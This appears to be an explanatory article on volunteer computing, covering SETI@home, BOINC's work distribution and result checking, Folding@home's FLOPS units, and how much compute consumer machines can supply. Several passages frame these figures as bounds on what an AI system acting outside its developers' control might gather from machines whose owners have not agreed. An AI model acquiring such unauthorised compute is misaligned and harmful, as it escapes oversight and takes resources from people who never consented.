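# Volunteer Computing at Its Peak: SETI@home, BOINC, Folding@home's 2020 Exaflop, and What Unwilling Machines Could Supply

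## What volunteer computing is and how its power is measured

Volunteer computing means running scientific calculations on computers, phones and game consoles that their owners lend to a research project. Most owners are private individuals with ordinary machines, and they pay for the hardware and electricity themselves. The forerunners were the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which has searched for very large prime numbers since 1996, and distributed.net, which began using volunteers' machines to break encryption keys in 1997.

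Volunteer projects offer the best evidence of how much computing power consumer machines can supply together, because they have gathered such machines by the hundred thousand. One of them, the disease-research project Folding@home, reported more than an exaflop in spring 2020. Their record is also relevant to how much power a criminal, or an AI system acting outside its developers' control, might gather from machines whose owners have not agreed. Whether the volunteer figures are an upper limit for that case depends partly on what they measure, which differs from figure to figure.

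### The work-unit cycle

A volunteer starts by installing a small program called the client. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) describes how the client works in the software that most volunteer projects share. The client requests work from the project's server, which sends back a work unit, a self-contained piece of the larger calculation, along with the program needed to run it. The host (one computer taking part in a pool) computes the answer at the lowest priority its operating system allows, so that anything the owner is doing goes first. The client then uploads the result and requests more work. Because the client always opens the connection, a home firewall that blocks incoming traffic does not block these exchanges.

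Volunteer computing uses computers' idle time, which is plentiful. HTCondor, a University of Wisconsin–Madison system that runs jobs on idle office and laboratory machines, is based on the observation that desktops in a typical business sit unused for twelve or more hours a day. Anderson puts the availability of volunteers' machines, the fraction of time they are on and free to compute, at about 60% for desktops and 40% for mobile devices.

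But nobody can say which 60%. An owner may shut the lid halfway through a work unit or lose interest and uninstall the client, and new hosts join all the time. This coming and going is called churn. To handle it, the server gives each work unit a deadline and sends out another copy if no result arrives. The project also cannot assume that the results are correct, since some machines make errors and a few volunteers cheat. The basic remedy is to give the same unit to two unrelated hosts and compare their answers, which at least halves the pool's useful output unless the project finds a way to check less often.

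### Independent jobs and tightly coupled ones

All of this is tolerable only if no work unit has to wait for another. Rendering an animated film meets that condition. Once the artists have fixed the scenes, each frame can go to a different computer, and if one computer drops out, only its frame is late. Computer scientists use the term high-throughput computing for running many independent jobs when the number finished matters more than the speed of any one. Greg Thain of CHTC, Wisconsin's center for such work, says the aim is to minimize the time to finish all the jobs, not the time to run a single one.

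Now take the heat spreading through a frying pan. To simulate it, divide the pan into a grid of small squares and update every square's temperature again and again. In the simple version that Lawlor, in *Simulating Heat Flow in Parallel*, gives to students, each new temperature is the average of the four neighboring ones:

T_new(x, y) = ¼ [T(x−1, y) + T(x+1, y) + T(x, y−1) + T(x, y+1)]

If one computer simulates the left half of the pan and another simulates the right, each needs temperatures from the other to update the squares along the seam. Computing is called tightly coupled when machines must exchange data like this at every step and neither can continue until the exchange is complete. Lawlor notes that simulations of more complex physics have the same general pattern of communication. Ordinary AI training, in which many chips adjust one shared model, is also tightly coupled.

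Home internet connections are poorly suited to simulations in which computers must exchange results at every step. The devices in Anderson's survey of volunteer projects average 16.5 billion operations per second on their main processors. If a message between two homes takes a twentieth of a second, each host could have done about 800 million operations in the time it waits for one message, and a simulation may need millions of steps. Inside a supercomputer, the same message takes millionths of a second. Slow hosts add to the delay because the others must wait for them, and a host that drops out stops the whole calculation until it is replaced.

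Volunteer computing can still suit a tightly coupled subject. Climate models are as tightly coupled as any heat problem, yet volunteers have run them since 2003. Physics Today's *climate@home* describes how each volunteer's machine runs a whole climate model under slightly different conditions. The coupling stays inside one computer, and the scientists get thousands of separate runs to compare. This works when the model fits in a home computer's memory and many separate runs can answer the question. It doesn't help someone who needs a single large calculation done soon.

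### Operations, rates and precision

Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, multiplication or other arithmetic step on these numbers. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is 10^18, or 1,000 petaflops.

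How hard an operation is depends on precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7, and a 16-bit number about 3. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to fetch from memory, so the same chip is usually faster at lower precision. NVIDIA rates its RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, at 104.8 teraflops (a teraflop is 10^12 operations per second) with 32-bit numbers. The rating rises to 419 with 16-bit numbers, 838 with 8-bit numbers, and 1,676 with 4-bit numbers, and it doubles again if the chip can skip zeros. By these ratings, an exaflop takes about 9,500 cards at 32 bits and about 600 at 4 bits.

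Only certain programs can use most of that gain. The ratings at 16 bits and below come from circuits that only multiply matrices, which is most of what AI models need but a small part of what a typical physics simulation needs. Gaming cards are much slower at 64 bits, where NVIDIA's two previous generations ran at one sixty-fourth of their 32-bit rate. An exaflop figure is therefore nearly meaningless without a stated precision, and many are published without it.

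### Peak, sustained rate and total

Even at a fixed precision, headlines mix up three quantities. The theoretical peak is the rate the hardware would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy on every clock cycle. It comes from a specification sheet, and no real program reaches it. The sustained rate is the rate the machine maintains while running a real program, and it depends heavily on the program. The total is the number of operations completed over a day or a year, so it is a count of FLOP, not a rate.

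The gap between peak and sustained rate is clearest in supercomputers, because their owners publish both. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, is the fastest on the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking and kept first place in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The benchmark results below are from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and El Capitan's theoretical peak is from the full list, TOP500's *June 2026* (2026).

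| Measure, in exaflops | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 2.736 | 2.821 |
| Linpack (a large set of linear equations, 64-bit) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPL-MxP (mixed precision) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| HPCG (work that moves a lot of data) | 0.0220 | 0.0174 |

The ranking of supercomputers depends on which valid measure is used. LineShine is first on Linpack, the benchmark used for the official TOP500 ranking. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, would narrowly beat it on theoretical peak and would beat it by a factor of two at mixed precision. On HPCG, which TOP500 regards as closer to data-heavy practical work, LineShine reaches less than 1% of its theoretical peak.

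Volunteer pools have a similar gap between peak and delivered speed. In 2018, Anderson counted about 700,000 active devices delivering an average of 93 petaflops, or about 133 gigaflops each (a gigaflop is 10^9 operations per second). He estimated that a consumer computer of the time could reach a peak of over 3 teraflops, more than twenty times as much. Some of the shortfall comes from programs that cannot keep a graphics chip busy, and the rest comes from older machines and from hours when the owner has the machine switched off or needs it for something else.

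Total operations matter because pools grow and shrink. An exaflop held for one day is 8.6 × 10^22 operations, which Anderson's 93-petaflop pool would complete in eleven days. Many scientists care only about the total. According to the HTCondor project, they count operations per month or per year because their problems are too big for the rate in any one second to be very informative. AI training runs are also measured by total operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. At 93 petaflops, that many operations would take about three years and five months, if the pool could do the work at all.

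### Native and x86-equivalent FLOPS

Folding@home has published its computing power in two units. *FLOPS*, its question-and-answer page for volunteers, defines both. Native FLOPS are operations counted as the chip performs them. X86-equivalent FLOPS are an estimate of how many operations the same calculation would take on an x86 processor, the kind found in most PCs.

The native and x86-equivalent counts are the same for an addition or a multiplication, but they differ for functions such as exponentials and square roots. Graphics chips compute these functions very efficiently, and the native count treats an exponential as one operation. A PC processor has to build the same exponential from many simpler steps, so Folding@home's conversion table counts it as twenty operations. The table also raises the count for a logarithm from one to twenty, a square root from one to fifteen, and a reciprocal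 square root from two to sixteen. A graphics chip therefore gets a higher figure in x86-equivalent FLOPS for the same work done in the same time, because that figure is based on the operations a PC processor would need.

The overall difference is much smaller than a factor of twenty because most of the code is plain arithmetic. Folding@home supposes that perhaps one instruction in ten is expensive and gives the overall difference as closer to two. Nine additions and one reciprocal square root count as 11 native operations and 25 x86-equivalent ones, a ratio of 2.3. If the tenth instruction is an exponential, the ratio is 2.9, so Folding@home's "closer to 2x" implies either a mixture of expensive instructions or rather fewer of them than one in ten. A volunteer on the project's forum, in *Are my conversion for GPU flops relativly correct?*, took a ratio of 2.11 for NVIDIA chips from the project's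 statistics page.

Converting native FLOPS to x86-equivalent FLOPS can also lower a card's score. Cards from ATI, then NVIDIA's main rival, had to calculate each force between atoms twice, while other hardware calculated it once. Folding@home left the duplicates out of the x86-equivalent count, so ATI cards scored half as much in that unit as in native FLOPS. This is some evidence that Folding@home acted in good faith. In the post announcing the new unit, Folding@home said that the change would raise the project's overall estimate and that it was meant to allow a fairer comparison with the way others count.

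Converting to x86-equivalent FLOPS is fairer for comparing a graphics card with a PC on Folding@home's own calculations, but it is misleading to compare the converted total with a supercomputer's Linpack score. Linpack runs at 64 bits and consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, which the conversion leaves unchanged, so a supercomputer's score includes no extra credit for computing exponentials efficiently. Folding@home's 2020 exaflop was in x86-equivalent FLOPS, so any comparison with a supercomputer has to begin by undoing the conversion.

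### Two meanings of "upper bound"

Someone who calls the volunteer peak an upper bound on what consumer machines could supply may mean a physical limit (the most that all existing machines could do at full speed) or a record (the most that anyone has mobilized so far).

Consumer hardware has far more computing power than volunteers contribute. Anderson estimated the ceiling by multiplying 2 billion desktop and laptop computers by 3 teraflops each, which gives 6,000 exaflops. The volunteer pool at the time supplied 93 petaflops, less than 1/60,000 of that. He then adjusted for studies suggesting that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and for desktops being available about 60% of the time. Together, these adjustments reduce the estimate to between 180 and 360 exaflops. Anderson described the near-term potential as "hundreds of ExaFLOPS."

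That estimate looks generous. It assumes that every computer in the world has the peak speed of a new one, that computers deliver their theoretical peak in practice, and that everybody has heard of volunteer computing. At the 133 gigaflops that volunteers' devices actually averaged, the same 5% to 10% of 2 billion computers would supply between 13 and 27 exaflops. Hardware has improved a good deal since 2018, so neither range describes the present, but the difference between them shows how far delivered computing power can fall below the theoretical peak.

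The physical ceiling applies to all computing, whether stolen or volunteered. The volunteer record is only a lower bound on what is possible, since more might be achieved. Treating it as an upper limit on what unwilling machines could supply requires the further premise that having owners' consent always adds more computing than requiring it excludes.

That premise has some merit. A willing owner installs the client, leaves the computer on overnight, puts up with the fan noise and pays the electricity bill, while an intruder who makes the fan roar risks losing the machine. But the small size of the volunteer pools counts against it. Anderson's 700,000 devices were about one in 2,900 of the world's desktops and laptops. Most of the other owners had never heard of the projects or had not cared to join, and an intruder does not need owners to know about a project or agree to join it.

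## SETI@home, 1999 to 2020

SETI@home was the first volunteer computing project to reach a mass public. Volunteers' machines searched recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico for signals that no known natural source produces, as part of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). *Is anyone talking?* (Moretti, 2001) dates the idea to 1994, when David Gedye saw a television program about the 25th anniversary of the first moon landing and wondered whether a search for alien signals could also bring people of many nations together. He took the idea to David Anderson, who had taught him computer science at Berkeley, and to the astronomer Dan Werthimer. They spent about three years without funding. According to *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer* (Charlene Anderson, 2006), the Planetary Society, a space-advocacy group, put up the first $100,000 with help from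 Paramount Pictures. The project opened to the public on 17 May 1999.

### From recording to work unit

Most radio searches analyze the signal at the telescope, using special hardware that must keep pace with the incoming data. SETI@home instead recorded the raw signal and let home computers take as long as they needed to analyze it (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, *SETI@home*, 2025). The recorder captured a band 2.5 megahertz wide around 1.42 gigahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms emit. Astronomers anywhere in the galaxy would have reason to monitor that frequency, so it is a sensible choice for a beacon. Arecibo had no fast internet link, so the recordings went to Berkeley by post, first on tape and later on disk drives.

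At Berkeley, a program called the splitter divided the band into 256 slices, each a little under 10 kilohertz wide, and cut every slice into 107-second pieces called work units. Consecutive work units overlapped by about 20 seconds. A fixed point in the sky usually took about 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, so the whole crossing fell inside at least one work unit, and no PC needed data from another.

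Most of the computing went into correcting for motion. The Earth turns, and a transmitter on another planet would turn with that planet, so a steady tone would arrive with a slowly changing frequency. To pick a faint tone out of noise, the client used a Fourier transform, which sorts a stretch of signal into narrow frequency channels. The finest channels were 0.075 hertz wide and needed 13.4 seconds of signal. A tone drifting by just 1 hertz per second would cross about 180 of them in that time and be lost in the noise. The client therefore corrected the data for an assumed drift rate before looking for a tone. In its final form, it tried 123,000 drift rates for a typical work unit. At each rate it repeated the search at 15 channel widths, up to 1,221 hertz, because wide channels are better for catching short pulses.

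The client looked for five patterns. A spike was a single channel with at least 24 times the average noise power. A Gaussian was a tone that grew and faded as a fixed source would when the telescope swept past it. The other three were regular pulses, sets of three evenly spaced pulses, and waveforms that repeated after a short delay. The PC sent back a short list of these detections, almost all worthless. Pure noise produces one spike per work unit on average, and real recordings produced about seven.

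### Why a modem was enough

A work unit was slightly more than 350 kilobytes, which Moretti says took about two minutes to download over a 28.8-kilobit modem. *Taking Part in the Search* (Ward, 2001) reports that members of a National Space Society team had spent 179 years of processor time on 97,235 work units. That averages about 16 hours per unit, so a single modem could have kept nearly 500 such PCs supplied.

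It is possible to estimate the number of operations too. distributedcomputing.info's *Active Distributed Computing Projects* records that SETI@home passed 10^21 operations on 26 September 2001. According to the same site, volunteers had processed 268 million work units by about the end of 2000 and 721 million by December 2002, so the count on that September day lay somewhere between:

10^21 operations ÷ (268 to 721 million units) ≈ 1.4 to 3.7 trillion operations per unit

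Dividing this by 350,000 bytes gives 4 to 11 million operations per byte downloaded. An early description by Washington Apple Pi, a Macintosh users' group, lists only 175 billion operations per unit, or half a million per byte, perhaps because the first clients tried fewer drift rates. In *Going public* (2004), Anderson, the project's leader, gives a high ratio of computing to data as a general requirement for this kind of work, since otherwise moving the data may cost more than doing the computing centrally.

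SETI@home's bottleneck was its network connection at Berkeley. According to a project notice reproduced in Slashdot's *Seti@Home Bandwidth Problems* (2002), it had been using about 25 megabits per second of the university's outgoing capacity. When other campus traffic grew in January 2002, administrators gave SETI@home lower priority, and its share fell to an average of 6 megabits per second at busy times. Volunteers' screensavers displayed connection errors. The 25 megabits per second that had supplied several hundred thousand machines is a rate that one household with a good connection can now receive.

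Recording and sending raw data limited SETI@home to a narrow band of 2.5 megahertz. SERENDIP VI, another instrument at Arecibo, covered 280 megahertz, but by Korpela and colleagues' comparison it was only about an eighth as sensitive. SETI@home used its spare computing power to search its small range of frequencies very thoroughly.

### Members, machines and teraflops

The organizers had hoped for 100,000 participants, according to *The People's Supercomputer* (Brown, 2000). Within a month about 200,000 PCs were running the program, and by 2001 about a million were.

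Much larger numbers also circulated, because the project counted everyone who had ever signed up. Brown reported 2 million members in May 2000, of whom half a million were steady participants. Guinness World Records' *Largest distributed computing project* lists 4,320,471 users by March 2003, and Charlene Anderson's history gives a total of nearly six million. Korpela and colleagues reported that the number of active participants peaked at about one million, during a surge that followed the launch and about a year of heavy media coverage, and then gradually declined. By 2006 about 350,000 computers were active. Multiplying the membership by the speed of a PC would have overstated the available computing power more than tenfold.

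Even the active counts are easy to misread, because some count computers and others count participants. In his 2004 paper on BOINC, which grew out of SETI@home, Anderson wrote that SETI@home ran on about 1 million computers and that it had over 500,000 active participants. These figures can both be correct if participants had an average of about two computers each.

The speed of the pool is harder to establish. According to distributedcomputing.info, the project was running at "an average of 71 TeraFLOPs/second" when it reached 10^21 operations in September 2001. IBM's ASCI White, the fastest single computer, ran at 12.3 teraflops. The 71 cannot be an average since launch, because 10^21 operations over 863 days works out at 13 teraflops. It is also hard to believe as the rate at the time, because volunteers completed about seven work units per second in 2001 and 2002, which at 1.4 to 3.7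 trillion operations each makes 10 to 27 teraflops. Infoplease gave a figure of about 15 teraflops in the same period, and noted that SETI@home had cost $500,000 and ASCI White $110 million.

By 2004, Anderson put SETI@home's rate at over 70 teraflops in one article and more than 60 in another. He compared it with the 35 teraflops of Japan's NEC Earth Simulator, which had become the world's fastest supercomputer in 2002. If the work-unit estimate is roughly right, the Earth Simulator was faster than SETI@home when it started up, and the well-known two-to-one lead dates from 2004 at the earliest. The comparison is also loose because the Earth Simulator's figure was a Linpack score, while SETI@home's came from its own signal-processing code. Still, a university group with half a million dollars had assembled a system in the same class as the world's best supercomputers.

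### Credit, cheating and other people's computers

Publicity brought in volunteers, as did the screensaver, which showed moving graphs of the search for aliens to anyone walking past an idle PC. Keeping volunteers took more work. In a poll, many participants said they cared about the science, so the project published regular news of it. The project also awarded credit, a score for the amount of computing done, and ranked people by credit on public leader boards. Volunteers could form teams, which had their own leader boards. Korpela and colleagues report that some people recruited relatives to raise their team's standing and others bought computers with several graphics cards just to run SETI@home.

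Competition made participants' contributions very uneven. The National Space Society team had 142 members, and the eight most productive, whom Ward lists first, had completed 53% of its work units. Losing a few such enthusiasts would matter more than losing dozens of ordinary participants.

It also gave people a reason to cheat. "As soon as you offer any kind of incentive, you will invite cheating," a former executive of a commercial distributed-computing company told The New York Times. Some SETI@home volunteers altered the software to claim credit for work their machines had not done. Machines running unaltered software also returned wrong results, often because the processor had overheated after its owner overclocked it (ran it faster than its rated speed). False results were worse for the scientists than false claims of credit, because they could hide a real signal or produce a spurious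 one.

The remedy was to send each work unit to more than one machine and compare the answers. In 2001, Moretti reports, the server used three machines and accepted an answer that two of them shared. Under BOINC, it used two machines and added a third only if they disagreed. The answers did not have to match exactly, because different processors round numbers differently and the small differences build up through a long calculation. The server accepted frequencies within 0.1 hertz of each other and powers within 1%. To stop a cheat from supplying both answers, BOINC sent each user at most one copy of a work unit. It could also grant everyone the lowest credit that any of the matching machines had claimed, so there was little to gain by inflating a claim.

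Once a computer had returned a run of verified results, the team later began to double-check its work only occasionally, at random, until it failed a check. This cut the overhead from 50% to a few percent. The method works because most volunteers are honest and stay long enough to build up a record.

Some people volunteered computers they did not own. Two early cases involved other volunteer projects. In 1998 a consultant set a Colorado phone company's computers to searching for primes for GIMPS. His supervisor had given permission and he faced no charges, but the FBI confiscated his own computers. The following year a system administrator installed a volunteer computing client on hundreds of machines at a technical college in Georgia without permission. Police arrested him, the college put its losses at more than $400,000, and he accepted 80 hours of community service and a $2,100 fine.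 In a milder case, a student in Germany repaired friends' PCs and installed the software as a kind of payment, sometimes without their knowledge.

Duplication can't detect unauthorized installations, because an office PC returns valid results whether or not its owner approved the software. A project's server has no way to check who owns the host, and in 2004 BOINC included tools for installing the client remotely on large numbers of machines. Employers and the police were left to deter unauthorized use. An unknown share of the computing credited to volunteers therefore came from machines whose owners had never agreed to take part.

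### Twelve billion detections and 92 candidates

SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020, as large numbers of volunteers were joining Folding@home to help with COVID-19 research. At the end it had about 91,000 active users and 145,000 active computers. Its researchers still had to look through everything the volunteers' machines had found.

*SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025) reports on that second stage, which started with about 12 billion detections. The team removed those that looked like radar, satellites and other human interference, then searched the rest for groups that could have come from one source, seen at the same point in the sky on different occasions up to 14 years apart. They compared detections from the whole period on a computing cluster at a German research institute, not on volunteers' PCs. This produced a ranked list of about 20 million groups.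 People had to judge the best by eye, and they had time for about 1,000 and kept roughly 200.

To test whether a real signal would have survived all this, the team planted artificial ones in the data and counted how many reached the top 1,000. The test showed that the telescope, which other astronomers were steering, was usually moving too fast to catch the narrowest signals, a weakness that more computing could not fix. SETI@home achieved its best sensitivity over only about 2% of the sky.

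Arecibo collapsed in December 2020, leaving FAST, a larger dish in China, as the only telescope sensitive enough to check the candidates. The team obtained 23 hours on it, enough to observe 92 candidates for 15 minutes each, and had reobserved 80 by the time of the paper. Anderson told Local News Matters, apparently earlier, that about half had been checked without a hit and that he thought the chances for the rest were slim.

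The final analysis used only recordings from 2006 onward, because a new receiver installed that year was more than ten times as sensitive. None of the candidates came from the years when SETI@home had its million participants.

### Fewer machines, more computing

Between 2006 and 2020, the number of active computers on SETI@home fell 60%, from 350,000 to 140,000, while the project's total speed rose from about 100 teraflops to 600. The average computer's contribution rose 15-fold, from 0.29 gigaflops to 4.3.

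Faster processors explain some of this, but the larger change came around 2010, when SETI@home began to use graphics chips. In Korpela and colleagues' breakdown of the Windows clients, versions for graphics chips did 86% of the computing. The median work unit took 8,229 seconds (about 2.3 hours) on an ordinary processor and 548 seconds (about 9 minutes) with the most-used graphics version. In 2001, the National Space Society's volunteers had needed 16 hours per work unit.

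The project's lifetime total is uncertain. *Current and Nascent SETI Instruments* (2011) reports a rate of 200 teraflops and a total of over 1.4 × 10^22 operations up to that year, while Korpela and colleagues give roughly 6 × 10^23 for the whole project. Nine more years at 600 teraflops would add only 1.7 × 10^23 to the 2011 total, so either the pool ran well above that rate for part of the 2010s or the two sources counted operations differently. A machine sustaining one exaflop would match the larger total in about a week.

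At its most popular, volunteer computing supplied less than a ten-thousandth of an exaflop, by Anderson's 2004 figure of 70 teraflops from a million computers. That is 70 million operations per second for each machine. Reaching an exaflop would have taken 14 billion such PCs, about two for every person then alive, or 233 million of the average SETI@home computer of 2020. A single RTX 5090 gaming card has a higher rated 32-bit peak than the rate Anderson reported for the entire pool.

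## BOINC, the shared platform for volunteer projects

The first version of SETI@home used one program to fetch work units, analyze the radio signal, and return results, so volunteers had to install a new copy whenever the scientists changed the analysis. David Anderson, who led the project, decided to separate the analysis from the data transfer. In *A brief history of BOINC* (Anderson, 2022), he recalls writing the core of the replacement in a few months, mostly in a Berkeley café. He named it the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing, or BOINC.

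Scientists supply the scientific software, and BOINC distributes the work, checks the results and credits the volunteers. The first project to use it, Predictor@home, began studying protein structures in 2004. SETI@home moved over in 2005, according to Korpela and colleagues, and about 50 projects have used BOINC. They include Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars and gravitational waves, and Rosetta@home, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

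### From request to result

Each project runs its own server. A volunteer installs a single client, attaches it to one or more projects and can set the share of computing each one gets. The client keeps a small stock of work units on the host so the processor stays busy if the connection fails or a project's server goes down. When the stock runs low, the client sends a request to a project. According to Anderson's 2018 paper on BOINC, the request includes a description of the host's hardware and operating system, the amount of work requested, and the fraction of time each processor has been free.

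The server then has to find a program that will run on that host. Volunteers' computers differ in processor, operating system, graphics chip and driver, so projects prepare many versions of the same program, each with a rule for which computers can run it. SETI@home had 86 versions of two programs. If several versions would work, the server picks the one with the highest estimated speed. The estimate uses the host's own record once the host has completed more than ten work units with that version, and the average for all hosts until then. Volunteers can also build their own versions if a project publishes its code. Some SETI@home volunteers did so for graphics chips, and the project later adopted many of their improvements.

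Before sending a work unit, the server estimates whether the host can finish it by the deadline. A calculation that needs 10 hours of processor time takes about 17 hours on a computer that is available 60% of the time. It takes about 33 hours if the owner has also set the client to compute for only half of that time. The server adds the time needed for work already waiting on the host, and if the total would pass the deadline, it sends the work unit to another host.

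Owners can keep their computers cool by throttling the client, which makes it pause and resume the calculation every few seconds. They can also restrict computing to certain hours or to times when nobody is using the computer, and cap memory, disk space and network traffic. On a phone, BOINC computes only while the phone is plugged in and fully charged. These settings make volunteering tolerable, but each reduces how much computing the pool delivers.

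Anderson suggests a deadline of a few weeks for work that isn't urgent. A shorter one can backfire because it rules out slower hosts.

Volunteers also need protection from the projects. Someone who broke into a project's server could try to send malicious software to every computer attached to it, so the client accepts a program only if it has a digital signature made with the project's private key. Anderson recommends keeping that key on a computer that never connects to a network. On Windows and Mac computers, the programs run under a separate account that cannot read or change the owner's files.

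### Checking results from strangers

BOINC adopted SETI@home's practice of sending each work unit to two hosts and comparing the answers as its general method. This works well when rounding differences stay small, but in a simulation of moving molecules they grow until two correct answers look quite different. For such projects, BOINC sorts computers into classes by processor and operating system and sends both copies of a work unit to the same class, where correct answers match exactly. Anderson credits the idea of sorting computers this way to Michela Taufer, who created Predictor@home.

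The cost of duplication depends on how much of the work the server duplicates. If it duplicates a fraction *p* of the units, the useful share of the pool's computing is:

useful share = 1 ÷ (1 + *p*)

Duplicating everything gives 50%. Duplicating one unit in ten gives 91%, and one in fifty gives 98%.

BOINC lowers *p* through adaptive replication, its name for the occasional checks that SETI@home used on hosts with good records. The server counts each host's verified results separately for each version of the program, because a computer with a working main processor may have a faulty graphics chip. Once the count passes a threshold, the probability that the server duplicates a job falls toward zero as the count rises. A volunteer could build a good record and then start to cheat, but the occasional checks continue. Anderson says the system can keep errors rare even when some volunteers are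 malicious.

How much capacity this recovers depends on how long hosts stay. Suppose the threshold is 10 results and the server duplicates the *N*th unit with probability 10/*N* after that. A reliable host that completes 1,000 units has about 56 duplicated, so 95% of the computing is useful. If the host leaves after 20 units, about 17 are duplicated and only 55% of the computing is useful, barely better than duplicating everything.

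### Availability and churn

In 2006, researchers analyzed the processing power, memory, disk space and network speed of more than 330,000 hosts in one volunteer project, along with their availability, turnover and owner-set limits. They concluded that volunteers' computers could handle work that needed far more data, memory or storage than the projects of the time. This implies that processing power, rather than memory, disk space or network speed, limited those projects.

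Estimates of availability have since varied fairly little. Anderson gave an average of 65% in *The Limits of Volunteer Computing* (2011) and 70% in *Volunteer Computing in the Next Decade* (2012), and his 2018 figure for desktops was about 60%. A volunteer pool therefore loses roughly a third of its hardware's time before counting any inefficiency in the programs.

Churn is more severe. In the 2012 talk, Anderson reported that hosts stay active for about 100 days on average and that their active lives follow an exponential distribution, so a host that has been in the pool for a year is as likely to leave tomorrow as one that joined last week. About a quarter of hosts leave within a month and nearly two thirds within 100 days, and only about one in forty remains after a year. A pool of 700,000 such hosts would lose about 7,000 a day and need some 2.6 million new ones a year to stay the same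 size.

Churn disrupts long calculations most. Some of Climateprediction.net's work units took six months on slower computers, and by the same distribution only about one host in six lasts that long. BOINC therefore lets a program send back partial results while it is still running, and volunteers earn partial credit for them.

For projects with a lot of data, the project's own internet connection can be a tighter limit than anything in volunteers' homes. In a 2012 talk, Anderson put a typical home connection at about 10 megabits per second and an institution's at 1 to 10 gigabits. At those speeds, 100 to 1,000 homes downloading at full speed would fill the institution's connection. Many Einstein@Home work units share the same large input files, so the project reduces traffic by sending hosts work that uses files they already have, where possible.

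### The size of the pool

BOINC's website shows a running total in petaflops, which it estimates by dividing the credit that volunteers earned in a day by 200 million. Credit is itself an estimate of the operations performed, based largely on running times and the rated speeds of processors. BOINC also gives credit for every valid copy of a work unit, so the total includes duplicated work.

The website converts credits per day to petaflops by dividing by 200 million, which makes 200 credits equal to one gigaflop sustained for a day. Anderson's 2018 paper defines a single credit as that much computing. By the paper's definition, BOINC's total for August 2026 would be 3 exaflops, and each computer would average 23 teraflops around the clock. That is not believable, so the website's conversion is almost certainly right.

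The table below mixes figures for BOINC with Anderson's figures for volunteer computing in general. The earliest figure is from Anderson's *Exa-Scale Volunteer Computing*, the 2010 figure is from Guinness World Records' *largest computing grid*, and the general figure for 2021 is from Anderson's *Globally Scheduling Volunteer Computing* (2021).

| Date | Pool described | Active computers or devices | Petaflops |
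|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | BOINC | 600,000 | 1 |
| August 2010 | BOINC | 527,880 | 5.4 |
| March 2011 | Volunteer computing | 800,000 | 14 |
| May 2012 | Volunteer computing | 700,000 | 12 |
| December 2018 | Volunteer computing | 700,000 | 93 |
| 2020 | BOINC | – | 41.5 |
| August 2021 | Volunteer computing | 900,000 | over 100 |
| November 2021 | BOINC | 136,341 | 20.2 |
| August 2026 | BOINC | 130,853 | 15.2 |

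The 93 petaflops for 2018 almost certainly includes Folding@home, which uses its own software. Anderson's paper gives the figure for volunteer computing as a whole without listing the projects, but BOINC alone is unlikely to have supplied that much. He wrote that three of BOINC's big projects, Einstein@Home, Rosetta@home and SETI@home, averaged about 1 petaflop each. There were about 30 volunteer projects, and even if all of them had been that size, they would have supplied only about a third of the total.

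The 2021 figures support the same conclusion. In August, Anderson reported over 100 petaflops and named Folding@home as the only major project outside BOINC. BOINC's own total in November was 20.2 petaflops, which leaves about four fifths of Anderson's total to other sources. If Anderson used Folding@home's x86-equivalent figure, his totals also combine two different units. His totals for 2011 and 2012 may include Folding@home as well, since BOINC would otherwise have had to grow from 5.4 to 14 petaflops in seven months.

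BOINC on its own had about a fifth as many computers in August 2026 as in 2008, but was about 15 times as fast. Most of that gain came early, and BOINC has since been getting slower. Between November 2021 and August 2026, the number of computers fell by only 4%, but active volunteers fell from 34,236 to 25,314 and total speed fell by a quarter. The average computer's contribution dropped from 148 gigaflops to 116, even though new hardware became much faster. Perhaps some of the volunteers with the most powerful machines left, or there was less work for graphics chips.

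### The potential of two billion PCs

The 180 to 360 exaflops that Anderson's 2018 estimate implies is between 1,900 and 3,900 times the 93 petaflops that volunteers actually supplied.

Most of this gap comes from participation. The estimate assumes that 5% to 10% of the world's 2 billion PCs take part. These 100 to 200 million computers would be 140 to 290 times the 700,000 devices that actually took part. The estimate also assumes that each computer delivers an average of 1.8 teraflops (3 teraflops for 60% of the time), which is 13.5 times the actual average of 133 gigaflops per device. Multiplying the two ratios gives the whole gap.

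Software accounts for part of the shortfall per device. Most of a PC's 3 teraflops comes from its graphics chip, and some large projects, including Rosetta@home and Climateprediction.net, have no program that can use it.

The evidence for the 5% to 10% participation rate is thin. Anderson cites work by David Toth, who described BOINC to three groups of students at Merrimack College in Massachusetts, stressing the science to one group, credit and competition to another, and community to the third. All three descriptions worked about equally well. Roughly 5% of the students said they would definitely run BOINC, and 10% to 15% said they might try it. A poll in Anderson's 2012 talk found that about 5% of people said they would pay $5 a month to help with research such as finding cancer treatments or predicting the climate.

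People who say yes in a survey may not follow through, and students at one college are a poor sample of the world's computer owners. In 2012, Anderson tentatively suggested that 50 million hosts might be taking part within five years. Six years later, he counted 700,000 devices.

Phones could increase the potential computing capacity further, since there were about 10 billion mobile devices in 2018 and the best had graphics chips comparable to a PC's. But app store rules restrict BOINC even when phone owners consent. BOINC has to download each project's program after installation, which Apple's rules forbid. Google's app store has a similar rule, so Android users have to get BOINC from its website or an alternative store. Running BOINC on a game console also requires the manufacturer's cooperation.

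### What a petaflop costs, and who pays

Anderson's 2018 paper puts the cost of running a typical project at about $100,000 a year, for a few servers and a part-time administrator. For comparison, he took a rented machine from Amazon that delivered 50 gigaflops for $0.24 an hour. A petaflop needs 20,000 of them:

20,000 machines × $0.24 × 8,760 hours ≈ $42 million a year

On these figures, renting costs 420 times as much as using volunteers.

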